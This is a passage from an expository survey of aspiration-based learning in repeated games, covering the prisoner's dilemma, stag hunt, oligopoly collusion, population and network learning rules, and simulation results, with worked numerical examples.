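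The stag hunt from the previous section works differently. Suppose both players choose the safe action, with payoffs and aspirations of 3. If A tries the ambitious action, A gets 0 and B gets 2. Both are disappointed, and B may try the ambitious action while inertia keeps A playing it. Both then get 4. One tremble is enough to escape the safe outcome, so that outcome cannot last even though it is risk-dominant. If the safe player got 3.5 instead of 2 when the actions differ, B would gain from A's experiment, and the safe outcome could last.

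Exact consistency is harder for mutual defection to satisfy. When one of two defectors trembles and cooperates, the pair gets 4 points that round instead of 2, so trembles raise their combined average slightly above 2. At least one player must then aspire to slightly more than the 1 point that mutual defection gives each of them, and is slightly disappointed by it. Whether defection lasts depends on how weakly the players respond to tiny shortfalls. Bendor and colleagues state that mutual defection is exactly consistent "under additional restrictions", but they do not spell these out and offer the proof only on request. They therefore prove a weaker result for defection than for cooperation.

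### Adjusting aspirations between blocks of play

The 1994 model identifies consistent aspirations but does not explain how players arrive at them. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) added an adjustment process. Players keep their aspirations fixed through a long block of games, then adjust them according to the gap between those aspirations and their average payoffs before the next block begins. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) suggests picturing this process as successive generations of players, each taking its aspirations from the average payoffs of earlier generations.

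The main result concerns *protected Nash equilibria*, in which a player who deviates alone cannot hurt the other player. An equilibrium is strict if a player who deviates alone always does worse. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is both strict and protected, because a player who switches to cooperation loses a point and gives its partner three more. The safe outcome of the original stag hunt is strict but not protected, because a player who leaves it lowers the partner's payoff by a point.

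A *pure steady state* is a pair of fixed actions, with matching aspirations, at which the process can come to rest. Every pure steady state gives both players at least their maximin payoffs, and it is either efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium. In the other direction, two kinds of action pair are always pure steady states:

- efficient pairs that give each player more than its maximin payoff;
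- strict protected Nash equilibria.

The players reach each of these from "non-negligible sets of initial aspirations", so neither kind requires aspirations to start at exactly the right values.

Suppose both players in the running game start with the same aspiration, and after each block they move their aspirations halfway toward their average payoffs. Suppose also that trembles are rare, but each block is long enough to contain many of them.

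If both players start with an aspiration of 2, play can settle only on mutual cooperation, so they average about 3. Their aspirations rise to 2.5, then 2.75, and on towards 3. If both start at 0.5, mutual defection satisfies them too. Play needs two nearly simultaneous trembles to leave mutual defection but only one to enter it, so they average about 1, and their aspirations rise to 0.75, then 0.88, and on towards 1. Because their aspirations rise only as far as the payoff they already get, they never learn that they could each get 3.

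Starting with aspirations that are too high does less harm in this example. At 3.5, no outcome satisfies both players, and their average payoff is below 3, so their aspirations fall until mutual cooperation satisfies them or very nearly does.

The 1998 paper uses a simpler test, which is whether play returns to the same outcome after one small change to one player's action probabilities. Mutual cooperation passes when both players aspire to a payoff of 3, and mutual defection passes when both aspire to 1. Bendor and colleagues found that these are the only stable pairs of fixed actions in the prisoner's dilemma. They also considered stable patterns in which the players keep mixing their actions. In these patterns, each player's average payoff must be at least their maximin payoff, and no single outcome can be better for both players.

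Mutual defection survives because an experiment by one defector benefits the other. Where experiments hurt the partner, inefficient equilibria tend to disappear. In oligopoly models without capacity limits, for example, the only stable pairs of fixed actions are those in which the firms collude as fully as possible. When firms compete by choosing output, a firm that experiments with producing more lowers the price for its rival, so the usual competitive equilibrium is not stable. In a model of two parties competing for votes, both end up proposing the median voter's preferred policy.

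These results imply that learners have some protection from each other. In a steady state, a player cannot remain below its maximin payoff, because its aspiration would fall until its safe action became satisfactory. This protection depends on both players following such rules. It can also fail within a single block, since a player with a high aspiration can still average 0.5 against a partner with a low one before its own aspiration adjusts.

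### Why the starting point matters in one model and not the other

Players change their aspirations slowly both in these results and in the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues, but two other assumptions differ.

| | Karandikar and colleagues | Bendor and colleagues, 1994 and 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| When aspirations change | after every round | never during play (1994), or only between blocks (2001) |
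| What trembles change | aspirations | action probabilities |

Trembles erase the influence of starting aspirations only if they disturb the aspirations themselves. In Bendor and colleagues' models, players can tremble out of any habit, but a player who aspires to a payoff of 1 still does so afterwards and will be content with mutual defection when it returns. In Karandikar and colleagues' model, a tremble can raise the player's aspiration above 1, and mutual defection then no longer satisfies the player.

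Updating aspirations during play can also lead players out of mutual defection, even if only actions tremble. Suppose both players are defecting with aspirations of 1, they use the switching rule from the previous section's examples, and λ = 0.99. A cooperates once by mistake, then defects again. B's payoff of 4 from that round raises its aspiration to 1.03, so a payoff of 1 is now slightly too low to satisfy it. The chance that B switches is only 3% in the next round and declines from there, but B's aspiration takes hundreds of rounds to return to 1. The probability that B tries cooperation before then is about 95%.

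Moving λ even closer to 1 hardly changes this figure, because the aspiration rises less but also takes longer to fall back. Once B cooperates, A gets 4 and its aspiration rises too, which can start the same climb towards cooperation as an aspiration tremble. With fixed aspirations, B would take the 4 points and still be satisfied with 1.

Which model is more realistic depends on how quickly people get used to a windfall. Bendor and colleagues cite psychological evidence that aspirations change more slowly than behavior does, but both models fit that evidence. The models differ on whether a few unusually good rounds can make an ordinary payoff disappointing during the game. If they can, players who start with low aspirations are much less likely to stay stuck with poor payoffs.

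### Adaptive aspirations and random payoffs

Letting aspirations adapt helps players who would otherwise be stuck with bad ones, but it doesn't always lead to good choices, even without a second learner. Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied a single decision-maker who reinforces actions that pay more than its aspiration and moves the aspiration towards the payoffs it gets. They found that this adjustment can improve long-run performance, because even the best action may always fall short of a fixed aspiration.

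But the adjustment can also keep the learner from consistently choosing the best action, because it leads to "probability matching", which Rivas (2011) defines as choosing an action as often as it turns out to be the best choice. If one of two buttons pays 1 point 70% of the time and the other pays 1 point the remaining 30%, a learner who matches probabilities presses the better button 70% of the time. It earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per press on average, while pressing only the better button would earn 0.7.

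The halving rule produces this behavior. The aspiration is an average of past payoffs of 0 and 1, so it stays between them, and every 1 counts as a success and every 0 as a failure. Whichever button the learner presses, the result has a 70% chance of moving it towards the better button and a 30% chance of moving it towards the worse one. In the long run, it therefore presses the better button 70% of the time. It never settles on the better button because that button sometimes pays 0, which always counts as a failure.

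This failure requires randomness. According to the 1994 paper, a single decision-maker with consistent aspirations always gets the highest possible payoff if each action's payoff is fixed. So when two learners keep defecting on each other, the cause is how each responds to the other, not an inability to find the best action in a predictable environment.

A partner in a game can supply the randomness, though. Suppose B ignores A's behavior and flips a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. A would do best by always defecting, which averages 2.5 per round. If A uses the halving rule and aspires to 2, then cooperating pays 3 or 0 and defecting pays 4 or 1, so each action succeeds half the time. A ends up cooperating in half of all rounds and averages 2, which matches its aspiration but is half a point less than it would get by always defecting.

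## Theory for many players: changing partners, populations and networks

When the same two learners keep playing each other, the victim's reaction soon cancels a defector's gain, but in a large population with changing partners, that reaction affects a different player.

### A new partner every round

Suppose everyone in a large population plays win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration between 1 and 3. All are cooperating when one player defects by accident. If the pairs are fixed, the two players involved are cooperating again two rounds later. If everyone draws a new partner each round, the defector gets 4 and so defects again on a new partner. The first victim gets 0, so it switches to defection and defects on a cooperator who had no part in the accident. There are now two defectors, and over the next two rounds the number grows to four and then eight.

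The growth slows once defectors start to meet each other, because each then gets 1 and switches back to cooperation. If x is the share of players who cooperate in one round, the cooperators in the next round are those who have just cooperated with each other and those who have just defected on each other:

next share = x² + (1 − x)².

The share falls from 90% to 82%, 70%, 58% and 51%, and then stays at 50%. The average payoff is 2 points a round instead of 3.

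Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a more general model with new partners every round. All players share one aspiration, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff. Players whose payoffs fall below it switch actions at a rate that rises with the shortfall. They showed that this process converges under quite general conditions. If players are responsive enough, a constant share of the population, always less than half, cooperates in the long run.

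The running game shows where the limit of one half comes from. The average payoff is 1 + 2x, so suppose the aspiration has settled there. Cooperators who met a defector miss it by 1 + 2x, and defectors who met a defector miss it by 2x. Everyone else is satisfied. Write f(s) for the rate of switching after a shortfall of s. The share of cooperators stays constant when as many players leave cooperation as join it:

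x(1 − x) f(1 + 2x) = (1 − x)² f(2x).

The exploited cooperators are more disappointed than the defectors, so they switch at a higher rate. The two flows can therefore balance only if cooperators are in the minority. If f is proportional to the shortfall, a quarter of the players cooperate and the average payoff is 1.5. At any moment the defectors average 1.75 and the cooperators average 0.75, which is below the maximin payoff of 1, but individuals keep moving between the two groups.

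Responsiveness matters because defectors fall only slightly short of the target when cooperators are rare. If f is proportional to the square of the shortfall, these defectors hardly react, and cooperation dies out.

Oechssler (2001), in *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels*, also set the aspiration equal to the population's average payoff, but found that win-stay, lose-shift leads to cooperation in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The result probably differs because partners stay together. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, lists Oechssler's model among those in which the same two players meet repeatedly.

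In the running game with fixed pairs, everyone cooperates within two rounds if at least one pair is already cooperating. That pair keeps the average payoff above 1, so two defectors both fall short of the average and switch to cooperation. A pair with one cooperator and one defector moves first to mutual defection and then to cooperation. With changing partners, the same rule levels off at 50% cooperation.

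### When strangers do the punishing

Dziubiński and Roy (2007), in *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational rules in Coordination Games*, conclude from this kind of contrast that stable partnerships are essential for full efficiency in the long run. Posch's own model is a counterexample. Its players change partners every round, but each can see another player's latest payoff, uses it as an aspiration, and switches actions if its own payoff was lower.

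The outcome depends on whose payoff players compare with their own. If they compare themselves with one randomly chosen person and then play against another, cooperation eventually dies out. For example, a starting share of 50% cooperators drops to 37.5% after one round. If they compare themselves with the partner they are about to play, everyone ends up cooperating.

Suppose a player who has just earned 4 by defecting meets someone who has just earned 3 from mutual cooperation. The cooperator has the lower payoff, so it switches to defection, and both get 1. The defector stops earning 4, even though the player it exploited is now playing someone else. If a player who has just earned 1 from mutual defection meets a cooperator who has just earned 3, the defector switches to cooperation, and both get 3.

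Cooperation spreads much faster if dissatisfied players copy their partner's last action instead of switching. With copying, both members of every pair act alike from the second round on, and the share of defectors is squared each round. A share of 90% falls to about 0.1% in six rounds.

Posch also added players who always defect. Some cooperation survives as long as they make up less than half of the population. When they are very rare, each alternates between payoffs of 4 and 1, because a partner who sees the 4 refuses to cooperate. They average 2.5, less than the 3 that the learners get from each other. But the result depends on players seeing their next partner's latest payoff, which most aspiration-based rules do not require. A permanent defector who could hide or misreport their payoff would do much better.

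### Firms that must keep up with the average

*Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) applies aspiration-based learning to an economy with many identical markets, each with its own fixed pair of firms. A firm that earns less than the economy's average profit for a long time risks bankruptcy, a takeover or new managers. Dixon therefore assumes that in the long run every firm aspires to at least the average profit, but never to more than it could earn under perfect collusion. Firms follow a satisficing rule, and when a firm falls short of its aspiration, every possible strategy has at least some minimum chance of being picked.

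Dixon proved that if a positive share of markets ever reaches the collusive outcome, the share of collusive markets tends to 100%. In a collusive market both firms earn at least the average profit, so neither ever changes its strategy. In other markets, at least one firm eventually falls below the average and starts experimenting. Some of these markets reach collusion by chance and stay there, which raises the average that the remaining firms must earn to be satisfied.

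In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that all firms end up cooperating, but the result depends on several assumptions.

- Splitting profits equally must be one way to reach the highest joint profit. The running game qualifies because mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points and a lopsided outcome only 4. In a version where lopsided outcomes gave the pair more than cooperation, Dixon found that the average could rise above the payoff from cooperation, so that even cooperators became dissatisfied. With random switching, only one market in eight was cooperating at any time.
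- Firms must sometimes try strategies that look bad. If they always switch to the best reply to their competitor, they never leave mutual defection. Any fixed chance of picking the other action, however small, restores the result.
- The firms must be equally profitable. Suppose one firm in each market earns half a point less than its competitor would in the same position. Mutual cooperation then pays 3 and 2.5, the average is 2.75, and the weaker firm is never satisfied. Dixon's remedy was to let weaker firms aspire to somewhat less than the average.

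Cooperation between firms can hurt their customers. Dixon's second example is a market in which two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If each firm plays its best reply to the other, the result is the Cournot equilibrium, but learning leads them to collude instead. The table adds the buyers' gain, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

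| | Competitive equilibrium | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Price | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Profit per firm | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| Buyers' gain | 0.222 | 0.125 |

Collusion raises the price by half. The two firms together gain 0.028, and the buyers lose 0.097, three and a half times as much. Collusion is still efficient under the definition used for learning rules, because that definition counts only the players' payoffs and the buyers are not players.

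The firms do not need to agree on anything, even tacitly, so a rule against price-fixing agreements would not apply to them. Dixon points out that the result holds even if each firm ignores its competitor's existence when choosing its output.

Buyers fare much better if firms compare themselves only with their direct competitors. Dixon contrasts his result with a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which the firms in a single market copy whichever earns most. As long as the price exceeds the cost of production, the firm that produces more earns more, so the others copy it and output rises until the price falls to cost. In Dixon's economy, a pair of firms that competed this hard would earn less than the average across all the other markets and start looking for another strategy.

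### Populations that switch without imitating

Vega-Redondo's firms learn by imitation, as do the players in most evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread because others copy them. *Aspiration dynamics* is an alternative for populations of limited size. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares its own payoff with a fixed target and switches actions with

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (payoff − target))).

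The number β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. With β = 2, a player one point below its target has an 88% chance of switching, and a player one point above it has a 12% chance. Satisfied players therefore sometimes switch, which they would not do under a satisficing rule, so even full cooperation keeps breaking down.

When β is close to zero, all players cooperate about half the time, whoever their partners are. In the running game, cooperating yields an average of 1.5 per partner and defecting 2.5, so defection has a slight advantage. The long-run share of cooperators is approximately 1/2 − β/8, or 48.75% for β = 0.1. This result doesn't depend on the target, because changing it affects both actions equally. It also doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, provided that payoffs are averages over a player's partners.

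With stronger responses, cooperation depends heavily on whether players revise their actions together. Two players with a target of 2 and β = 2 cooperate 73% of the time if both revise in every round, but only 35% of the time if they revise one at a time, as in aspiration dynamics. Two defectors who switch together both get 3 and usually keep cooperating. If only one switches, it gets 0 and will probably switch back at its next chance, while its partner gets 4 and has little reason to stop defecting.

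Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, compared aspiration dynamics with imitation. They proved that cooperation has an upper limit under imitation if three conditions hold:

- whenever some players cooperate and others defect, every defector earns more than every cooperator;
- players choose whom to copy by payoff alone, with no built-in preference for either action;
- occasional random changes of action, which Foster and colleagues call mutations, favor neither action.

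The long-run average share of cooperators then cannot exceed one half. If all payoffs were equal, the two actions would be interchangeable, so each would have an average share of one half. Giving defectors higher payoffs makes others more likely to copy them and less likely to copy cooperators, which can only lower cooperation. The first condition holds in the running game if every player plays against everyone else, so the limit of one half applies to imitators there too.

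Imitation can fail to produce cooperation even when cooperating is in a player's own interest. In a public goods game, N players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all players. Suppose there are four players, each contribution is 1 point, and r = 6. Each contribution then returns 1.5 points to the player who made it. If two players contribute, everyone receives 3 points, leaving the contributors with 2 and the others with 3. An imitator sees that non-contributors are doing better and copies them, even though a non-contributor who started contributing would raise their own payoff from 3 to 3.5.

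Players who look only at their own payoffs don't make this mistake as systematically. Foster and colleagues calculated the long-run results of aspiration dynamics for 280,000 combinations of settings, in groups of two to eight players with unequal contributions. When r was greater than N, so that contributing raised the individual's own payoff, cooperation exceeded one half in 90% of the combinations, most clearly when the target lay between what defectors and cooperators earned. Cooperation fell back towards one half when the target was low enough to satisfy defectors too, or so high that it satisfied nobody. In simulations with 100 players, cooperation was only just above one half even when r was well above N.

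When r was less than N, players had a real temptation to free-ride, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation did not exceed one half in any combination. Aspiration dynamics therefore exceeded the limit on imitation only where self-interest already favored cooperation. So ignoring other people's payoffs is not enough to produce cooperation in a group. This does not contradict Karandikar and colleagues' theorem, which covers two players whose aspirations adapt and who both revise their actions in every round.

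### Rules designed for networks

Engineers have a different reason to study these rules. They can choose the learning rule, so they look for one that leads to a good overall outcome when every agent in the network uses it. In a computer with many processor cores, for example, each running program might choose its own core using only information about its own speed, with no central controller to assign cores.

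*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* surveys several rules with elements of aspiration that work for any number of agents. The table lists them, along with the new rule that Georgios Chasparis proposes in that paper and analyzes further in a companion paper. A game is *weakly acyclic* if, from any combination of actions, players can reach a Nash equilibrium by changing their actions one player at a time, with each change benefiting the player who makes it. The last column applies each result to the running game.

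| Rule | Where play converges | Games covered | In the running game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based | Nash equilibria | weakly acyclic | mutual defection |
| Trial and error | Nash equilibria | generic | mutual defection |
| Mood-based | highest total payoff | generic | mutual cooperation |
| Aspiration learning (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma) | efficient outcomes | certain coordination games | not covered |
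| Chasparis's new rule | Nash equilibria | weakly acyclic, with positive payoffs | mutual defection |

A learning rule that is guaranteed to converge may therefore not produce cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rule that always converges to a Nash equilibrium always leads to mutual defection, which is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

Chasparis designed the new rule for noisy payoffs, which can make a satisficing agent abandon a good action. Among the earlier rules, only the benchmark-based one has a version for noisy payoffs. In that version, all agents hold their actions fixed during the same trial periods, so each can measure how well its action performs. The agents need a common schedule to do this, which can be hard to arrange in a network without central control.

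Under the new rule, each agent has a probability for each of its actions, and each round has three steps.

1. The agent draws an action from its current probabilities or, in a rare tremble, chooses one uniformly at random.
2. It raises the probability p of the action it has just played by step size × (1 − p) × factor. The factor equals the payoff if the payoff met the aspiration. After a shortfall the factor is smaller, but never less than a small positive number h.
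3. It moves its aspiration towards the payoff, much more slowly than it changes its probabilities.

The rule requires positive payoffs, so we add 1 to every payoff in the running game. Mutual cooperation then pays 4, and cooperating with a defector pays 1. Suppose the step size is 0.1, h = 0.01, and an agent with an aspiration of 4 is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates and gets 4, its probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If it gets 1 and the penalty for shortfalls is strong, the probability rises only to 0.5005. A measurement error changes the size of the step but not its direction, and the errors average out over many small steps.

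Chasparis proved that if trembles are rare and the errors are small and bounded, any number of agents with any number of actions spend almost all their time repeating fixed actions, with aspirations close to their payoffs. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) narrows down which combinations of actions last. In weakly acyclic games, only Nash equilibria remain as the step size and h approach zero, provided that any agent who leaves an equilibrium alone gets a lower payoff. An action whose payoff falls short of the agent's aspiration gains probability so slowly that an agent that trembles away from an equilibrium almost never settles on the new action.

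In some games this rule leads players to the better of two equilibria. Chasparis tested a stag hunt in which two players get 5 each if both choose the ambitious action and 4 each if both choose the safe one. If they choose differently, the ambitious player gets 1 and the safe player gets 3. Players using the new rule settle on the ambitious outcome, while those using an older version without aspirations settle on the safe one. When the players' actions differ, the safe player can raise its payoff to 5 by switching actions, and the ambitious player can raise its payoff to 4. Higher payoffs produce larger steps, so the switch to the ambitious action is more likely to last.

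In the prisoner's dilemma, however, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so the theorem implies that the agents end up there. Suppose they are cooperating and one of them trembles and defects. It earns more than before, so defection can become its new habit. When its partner later trembles too, the partner also earns more by defecting than by being exploited, so it adopts the same habit. The first defector now earns much less than it aspires to. Under Karandikar and colleagues' rule, this disappointment would make it try something else, which is how two players return to cooperation. Here, disappointment only slows the reinforcement of an action the agent already plays almost every time. An agent can leave mutual defection only by trembling, and an agent that cooperates by accident earns even less.

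Some of the guarantees are also slow to take effect. Smaller steps make agents less likely to drift away from an equilibrium but slower to reach it, and Chasparis warns that this may be too slow for engineering systems. The mood-based rule would lead to mutual cooperation, but its guarantee assumes that agents measure their payoffs exactly.

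## Simulations of aspiration-based learners playing each other

Most theorems on aspiration-based learning describe limiting cases where aspirations move extremely slowly or trembles almost never happen. Simulations cover more ordinary settings and measure how many rounds the learners need, which can determine whether a guarantee is useful in practice.

### Cooperation through a lucky run

*Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, simulated pairs of Bush-Mosteller learners, often in the running game with both aspirations fixed at 2. Macy and Flache found that two kinds of state attract such players.

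- In a *self-reinforcing equilibrium*, the players are certain to repeat a pair of actions that satisfies them both. Here the only such pair is mutual cooperation.
- In a *self-correcting equilibrium*, the players still choose at random, but the rises and falls in their probability of cooperating cancel out on average.

The second kind is easy to locate in this game. Suppose both players cooperate with probability p. When their actions match, p rises by ℓ(1 − p)/2, where ℓ is the speed of learning. When their actions differ, p falls by ℓp. The two effects balance when

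[p² + (1 − p)²] × (1 − p)/2 = 2p(1 − p) × p,

which gives p = 0.37. The players then average 1.73 points a round, far less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

From there, they reach lasting cooperation only by chance, through an unbroken run of mutual cooperation like the one in Bendor and colleagues' proof. The table gives the probability that an endless run begins immediately when both players cooperate 37% of the time.

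| Speed of learning ℓ | Share of the gap between p and 1 closed by one round of mutual cooperation | Chance that an endless run begins at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 in 670 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 1 in 340,000 |
| 0.0625 | 3.1% | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Izquierdo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs for each learning speed ℓ, with every player starting at a 50% probability of cooperating. With ℓ = 0.5, nearly all the players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With ℓ = 0.0625, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 37% after 2,097,152 rounds.

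Slow learning therefore hinders cooperation here, although slow aspirations help it in the theorem of Karandikar and colleagues. When λ is high, aspirations fall slowly, so players have time to find mutual cooperation, but if ℓ is low they hardly respond when they find it.

### What changes over very long runs and with small errors

Izquierdo and colleagues began their work because of a puzzle in Macy and Flache's results. In some experiments, every run "locked in" to mutual cooperation. But under Macy and Flache's rule, a player's probability of cooperating can approach 1 without ever reaching it, so a defection always remains possible. Any run in which the probability reached exactly 1 must have departed from the rule, perhaps because the computer rounded its numbers.

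As learners approach mutual cooperation, their most likely move can be towards it even though their average move is away from it. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.9 and ℓ = 0.5. There is an 82% chance that their actions match and both probabilities rise to 0.925, and an 18% chance that one player defects alone and both fall to 0.45. On average, the probabilities fall to 0.84. Average movements predict well what slow learners do for a long time, but they wrongly predict where play ends.

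Izquierdo and colleagues proved in 2007 that if both aspirations are above the maximin payoff and below the payoff from mutual cooperation, the players' probabilities of cooperating converge to 1, whatever the speed of learning. The 37% state is therefore temporary, even if it lasts longer than any simulation anyone is likely to run.

They also tightened the definition of a self-correcting equilibrium, because some states that met Macy and Flache's definition did not correct themselves. In one stag hunt, the expected changes cancel out when both players choose each action half the time, but any small departure tends to grow. The new definition requires the expected changes to lead back to the state from anywhere nearby.

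These results assume that players always carry out the actions they choose. If players occasionally play the wrong action, cooperation can break down. When two players with ℓ = 0.5 are almost certain to cooperate, one accidental defection lowers both players' probability of cooperating to about 0.5. The simulated pairs started at that probability, so they have to learn to cooperate again, which can take hundreds of rounds. If each player errs once in 1,000 rounds, an accident happens about every 500 rounds. With ℓ = 0.25, an accident lowers both probabilities only to 0.75, but the players often drift down to the 37% state and then take much longer to escape.

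Errors matter even more when aspirations are low. With both aspirations at 0.5, mutual defection satisfies the players too. Izquierdo and colleagues started 10,000 pairs at a 90% probability of cooperating. Without errors, about 70% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection. With rare errors, the simulations suggested that only mutual defection lasts. As in Bendor and colleagues' model, one mistake is enough to end mutual cooperation, but ending mutual defection takes two mistakes at about the same time.

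### Letting aspirations adapt

When aspirations change during play, the result depends on how fast they change and how strongly players respond to a payoff. Posch and colleagues analyzed win-stay, lose-shift players whose aspirations adapt. One version, called Yesterday, aspires to its payoff from the previous round. The table shows two such players in the running game, starting when A defects by accident after a long period of cooperation.

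| Round | A's aspiration | B's aspiration | Actions (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | C, D | 0, 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | D, D | 1, 1 |

Round 6 is the same as round 2, so the cycle repeats until another accident, and each player averages 1.5. If aspirations were fixed at 2, both players would have switched after round 2 and cooperated again in round 3. Here mutual defection never disappoints both players at once, because one has just earned 4 and the other 0.

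In the opposite version, called Faraway, aspirations barely change. Posch and colleagues found that these players cooperate if the temptation to defect isn't too large. The running game meets this condition, because its temptation of 4 is below the limit of 5 for players who always switch.

Masuda and Nakamura simulated cases between these extremes. Their players adjust probabilities as Bush-Mosteller learners do, but with the steeper response curve, whose steepness they call β. Defecting against a cooperator earns a player 5 instead of 4. Players start with a 50% probability of cooperating and an aspiration of 2.25, the average of the four payoffs, and play for 100 or 1,000 rounds. Masuda and Nakamura averaged 100 runs for each setting.

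Cooperation was common when β exceeded about 2.7 and aspirations moved slowly. At β = 3, mutual cooperation in the first round produces a stimulus of 0.98, which raises a 50% probability of cooperating to 99%. Under Macy and Flache's formula, the stimulus would be at most 0.27, enough to raise the probability to 64%. When Masuda and Nakamura simulated that formula with adapting aspirations, the players cooperated much less.

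Reliable cooperation did not require aspirations to change very slowly. In a version of the game where a cooperating player loses 1 point and gives the partner b points, the value of b needed for reliable cooperation barely changed until λ fell to about 0.75. At that value, a player's aspiration moves a quarter of the way toward the player's payoff each round.

Very slow aspirations caused a different problem, because their starting values affected the whole run. With λ = 0.999, 37% of the initial gap remains after 1,000 rounds. Masuda and Nakamura found that the starting aspiration stopped mattering within 1,000 rounds only if λ was below about 0.97. Above that, players whose aspirations started between 1 and 3 cooperated, since they were effectively playing win-stay, lose-shift, while players who started outside this range cooperated much less. A proof for the limit as λ approaches 1 therefore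 doesn't apply to runs that end before aspirations have moved.

These players also tolerated errors well, with cooperation declining only somewhat when each played the wrong action in 10% of rounds. The limiting case of a very large β and a fixed aspiration between 1 and 3 shows why. In every round, the two players intend the same action as each other, so their actions match unless exactly one of them errs. With 10% errors, they cooperate in 76% of rounds. Each error can prevent cooperation for hundreds of rounds between slower Bush-Mosteller learners, but here it usually does so for only two.

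Masuda and Nakamura then gave the two players different settings. A player with λ = 0.7 and β = 3 cooperated in most rounds with partners whose settings were similar. It cooperated less with a partner that responded only weakly to its own payoffs, but that partner did not exploit it.

Against fixed strategies, the same player earned more than 4.5 per round from an unconditional cooperator and about 1 from a constant defector. It earned about 2.5 from tit-for-tat, although steady cooperation would have earned 3. Masuda and Nakamura also put 25 learners into a population with 2,560 players who based each move only on the previous round, and let players copy more successful ones. The learners eventually took over, as they did in a second population with a wider variety of opponents.

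### More players and more actions

The S-algorithm responds as strongly as possible, because a player either keeps its action or draws a new one at random. Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters (2001), in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this kind of rule without random trembles. The rule led to mutual cooperation under a broad range of conditions, and high starting aspirations worked well.

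Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the test to a game with any number of players and actions. Each of N players has M units and decides how many to contribute to a group project. A player's payoff is

(average contribution − k × own contribution) / (M × (1 − k)),

where k lies between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes, but each player always gains by contributing less. With two players, one unit each and k = 2/3, this is the running game on a different scale, with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 in place of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

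In the first experiment, two players with k = 0.6 started with aspirations between 1.5 and 2, above anything they could earn together. Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting, with λ at 0.95 or 0.99. The average payoff was close to 1 when players had few possible actions, and it fell gradually as M rose to 20. The decline did little harm because players who missed full cooperation usually settled close to it.

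Adding players lowered payoffs more. With λ = 0.99 and starting aspirations between one and two times the highest possible payoff, the average payoff fell steadily as the group grew. With ten players and a moderate number of actions, it approached 0.5, the payoff expected from choosing at random.

The reason is that the players have limited time to find full cooperation. Suppose ten players have one unit each and k = 0.6. While all aspirations are between 0.75 and 1, only full cooperation satisfies everyone. Below 0.75, the players can also settle on an outcome where nine contribute and one does not. If they all choose at random, their aspirations take about 69 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.75, and the chance of full cooperation in any one round is 1 in 1,024, so they have about a 7% chance of finding it in time. The actual chance is lower, because a player who keeps its unit while at least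 four others contribute gets at least 1, which meets its aspiration, so it keeps defecting. With two players, random choices would produce full cooperation in one round out of four.

A higher λ gives the players more time. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, worked out how high it must be for n players with m actions each to settle, with probability q, on an outcome within ε of efficient. In many games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, it is enough that

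λ ≥ 1 − ε × ln(1 − 1/mⁿ) / (payoff range × ln(1 − q)),

if the players start with high aspirations and an efficient outcome stays within reach throughout the search. The table applies this formula to games with two actions and the running game's payoff range of 4, for q = 99% and ε = 1. The last column gives 1/(1 − λ), roughly how many rounds an aspiration takes to close most of the gap to a steady payoff.

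| Players | λ needed | Rounds for aspirations to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.984 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 140 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 580 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 19,000 |

The formula assumes the worst case, so it is pessimistic for most games. In simulations of a three-action version of Chicken, Crandall and Goodrich found that a less demanding estimate better matched the players' success. But the growth is exponential in the number of players, and a high λ requires a long wait.

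Other simple learners did worse in the group project. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience and usually plays the one with the highest estimate. Crandall and Goodrich report that Q-learners with one unit each cooperated about 40% of the time in pairs, 35% in groups of three and 20% in groups of ten. Two other rules almost always ended in defection: WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its action probabilities faster when it is losing, and Exp3, which is designed to do at least as well as the best single action would have done.

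### Where high starting aspirations help and where they fail

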